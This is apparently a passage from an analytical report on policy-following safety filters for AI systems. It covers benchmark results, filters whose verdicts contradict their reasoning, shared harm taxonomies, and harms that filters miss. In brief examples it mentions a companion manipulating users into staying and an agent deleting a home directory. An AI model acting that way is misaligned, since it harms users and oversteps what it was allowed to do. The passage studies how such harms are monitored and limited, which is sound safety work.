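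Training a filter on written policies helps most with similar policies. Pham and colleagues added policy examples from PolicyGuardBench's training set to their filter's training data, then tested the filter on three benchmarks. On PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a filter can tell if an AI agent broke a stated policy, the score rose from 64.78 to 70.26. It rose only from 74.93 to 75.32 on DynaBench, which uses other operators' rules, and from 66.40 to 66.54 on ATBench, a test of agent safety. The larger gain is good evidence that the filter learned PolicyGuardBench's family of policies, but it doesn't show much about whether the filter got better at reading policies in general.

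A reasoning filter can also interpret a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that identified a harm in their reasoning and then labelled the text safe, and others that blocked text after reasoning that it was acceptable. Training on examples where the verdict followed from the reasoning reduced both errors. Staff who review the goodbye rule should therefore check the verdicts, since a sensible explanation doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

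### Does anyone still need a maintained taxonomy?

In the results above, several models applied rules they had never seen with useful accuracy. If a filter can apply any rule, each operator could write a one-paragraph rule on the day a new harm appears, without waiting for a panel, a new code or the next release. This is a strong argument that blocking harmful text quickly may not require a shared taxonomy, though the results support only part of it.

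But the paragraph still has to define the harm. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that filters depend on clear definitions and that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI therefore published ready-made policies for six subjects, including dangerous challenges and romantic role-play. One of the outside groups that advised on them, everyone.AI, wrote its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance, which is close to the companion case. Operators who began by writing everything themselves are starting to share definitions, which are much of what a taxonomy's maintainer provides.

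Someone must also notice a harm before writing a rule about it. *SingGuard* ties every decision to the policy in force, so its filter may label a harm safe if no rule covers it. This is correct behaviour for a filter, but a log of its decisions would not record manipulative goodbyes as harmful until someone had learned of them another way.

The third problem is that violation rates are hard to compare when companies define violations differently. Suppose one company's rule counts any expression of sadness at a goodbye, and another's counts only threats. The first company reports violations in 4% of goodbyes and the second in 0.5%. The second company's companion may be less manipulative, or the company may have written a narrower rule. Neither a regulator nor a parent choosing an app could tell which from the figures.

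Defenders of local rules can reply that a common definition would be wrong for most operators. A horror game may need a character who begs the player not to leave, while an app for lonely teenagers should probably ban even mild pressure to stay. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt its policies because they know their own products and users best. Laws and cultures also vary, and a shared rule written to satisfy everyone could be too vague to enforce.

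The case for letting each AI company keep its own categories is convincing for deciding what to block, but much less so for counting harms. Drug regulators in two countries can act differently on the same side effect, one adding a warning and the other restricting the drug, while both code the reports in MedDRA, a shared medical terminology. AI companies could likewise block responses under their own rules and link each rule to a shared category for counting.

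That link isn't enough for comparing rates, because the local rules would still differ. Each company could also run the filter with one shared definition on a random sample of its conversations, without blocking anything. At 7.28 seconds each, 10,000 replies would take about 20 hours to check one after another. People would need to check some of the verdicts in each product, since the filter might make more mistakes on horror stories than on ordinary chat. Doing this every month is practical, but policy-reading filters only make a taxonomy easier to use, and someone still has to maintain the shared definition and publish its versions.

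### Harms that a text filter misses

A filter can judge only the text it receives. Some filters check one message or one exchange, while gpt-oss-safeguard can also classify a whole chat. Even a whole chat is too little to show a harm that builds up over many conversations. Suppose the goodbye rule lets the companion ask "Are you sure?" once per goodbye. If it asks every night and the user stays 20 minutes longer each time, the user spends about 120 extra hours a year with the companion, even though every reply passes the filter.

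To detect this, the company would have to measure behaviour over time, for example how long conversations continue after the first goodbye. Rewording the policy wouldn't help, because no single chat contains the evidence. An average across all users would protect privacy better than a record of each person, but it could hide a small group who never manage to leave.

Harm from an agent's actions is also hard to find in ordinary text. In the home-directory case, the agent's message was harmless, and only the record of its commands showed the deletion. Pham and colleagues used ATBench, a set of records of agents using tools, to test three filters designed for prompts and responses. All three scored below 10. Their own filter scored 66 after training on artificial examples that included agent records, and a filter specialised in such records scored 71.

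Training on the right kind of data clearly helps, but these filters classified complete records. A filter used that way can detect that an agent has deleted a directory, but can't prevent the deletion. To prevent it, the filter would have to check each command before it runs, when it may lack information about what the directory contains or whether the user has a backup. For irreversible actions, a permission limit is safer. An agent that can't delete anything outside one named directory won't erase the home directory, however a filter would have categorized the command.

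Other harms fall on people outside the conversation. Suppose a landlord uses a chatbot to answer 200 people who want to rent a flat. Every refusal is polite, and none mentions where the applicant comes from. Discrimination might become visible only if someone compared the refusals with the applications and found that equally qualified people with foreign names got most of the refusals. The filter checks each refusal separately, so it can't make this comparison. The applicants are unlikely to report the problem because they may not know that an AI system was involved. An auditor could find the pattern by sending applications that differ only in the name.
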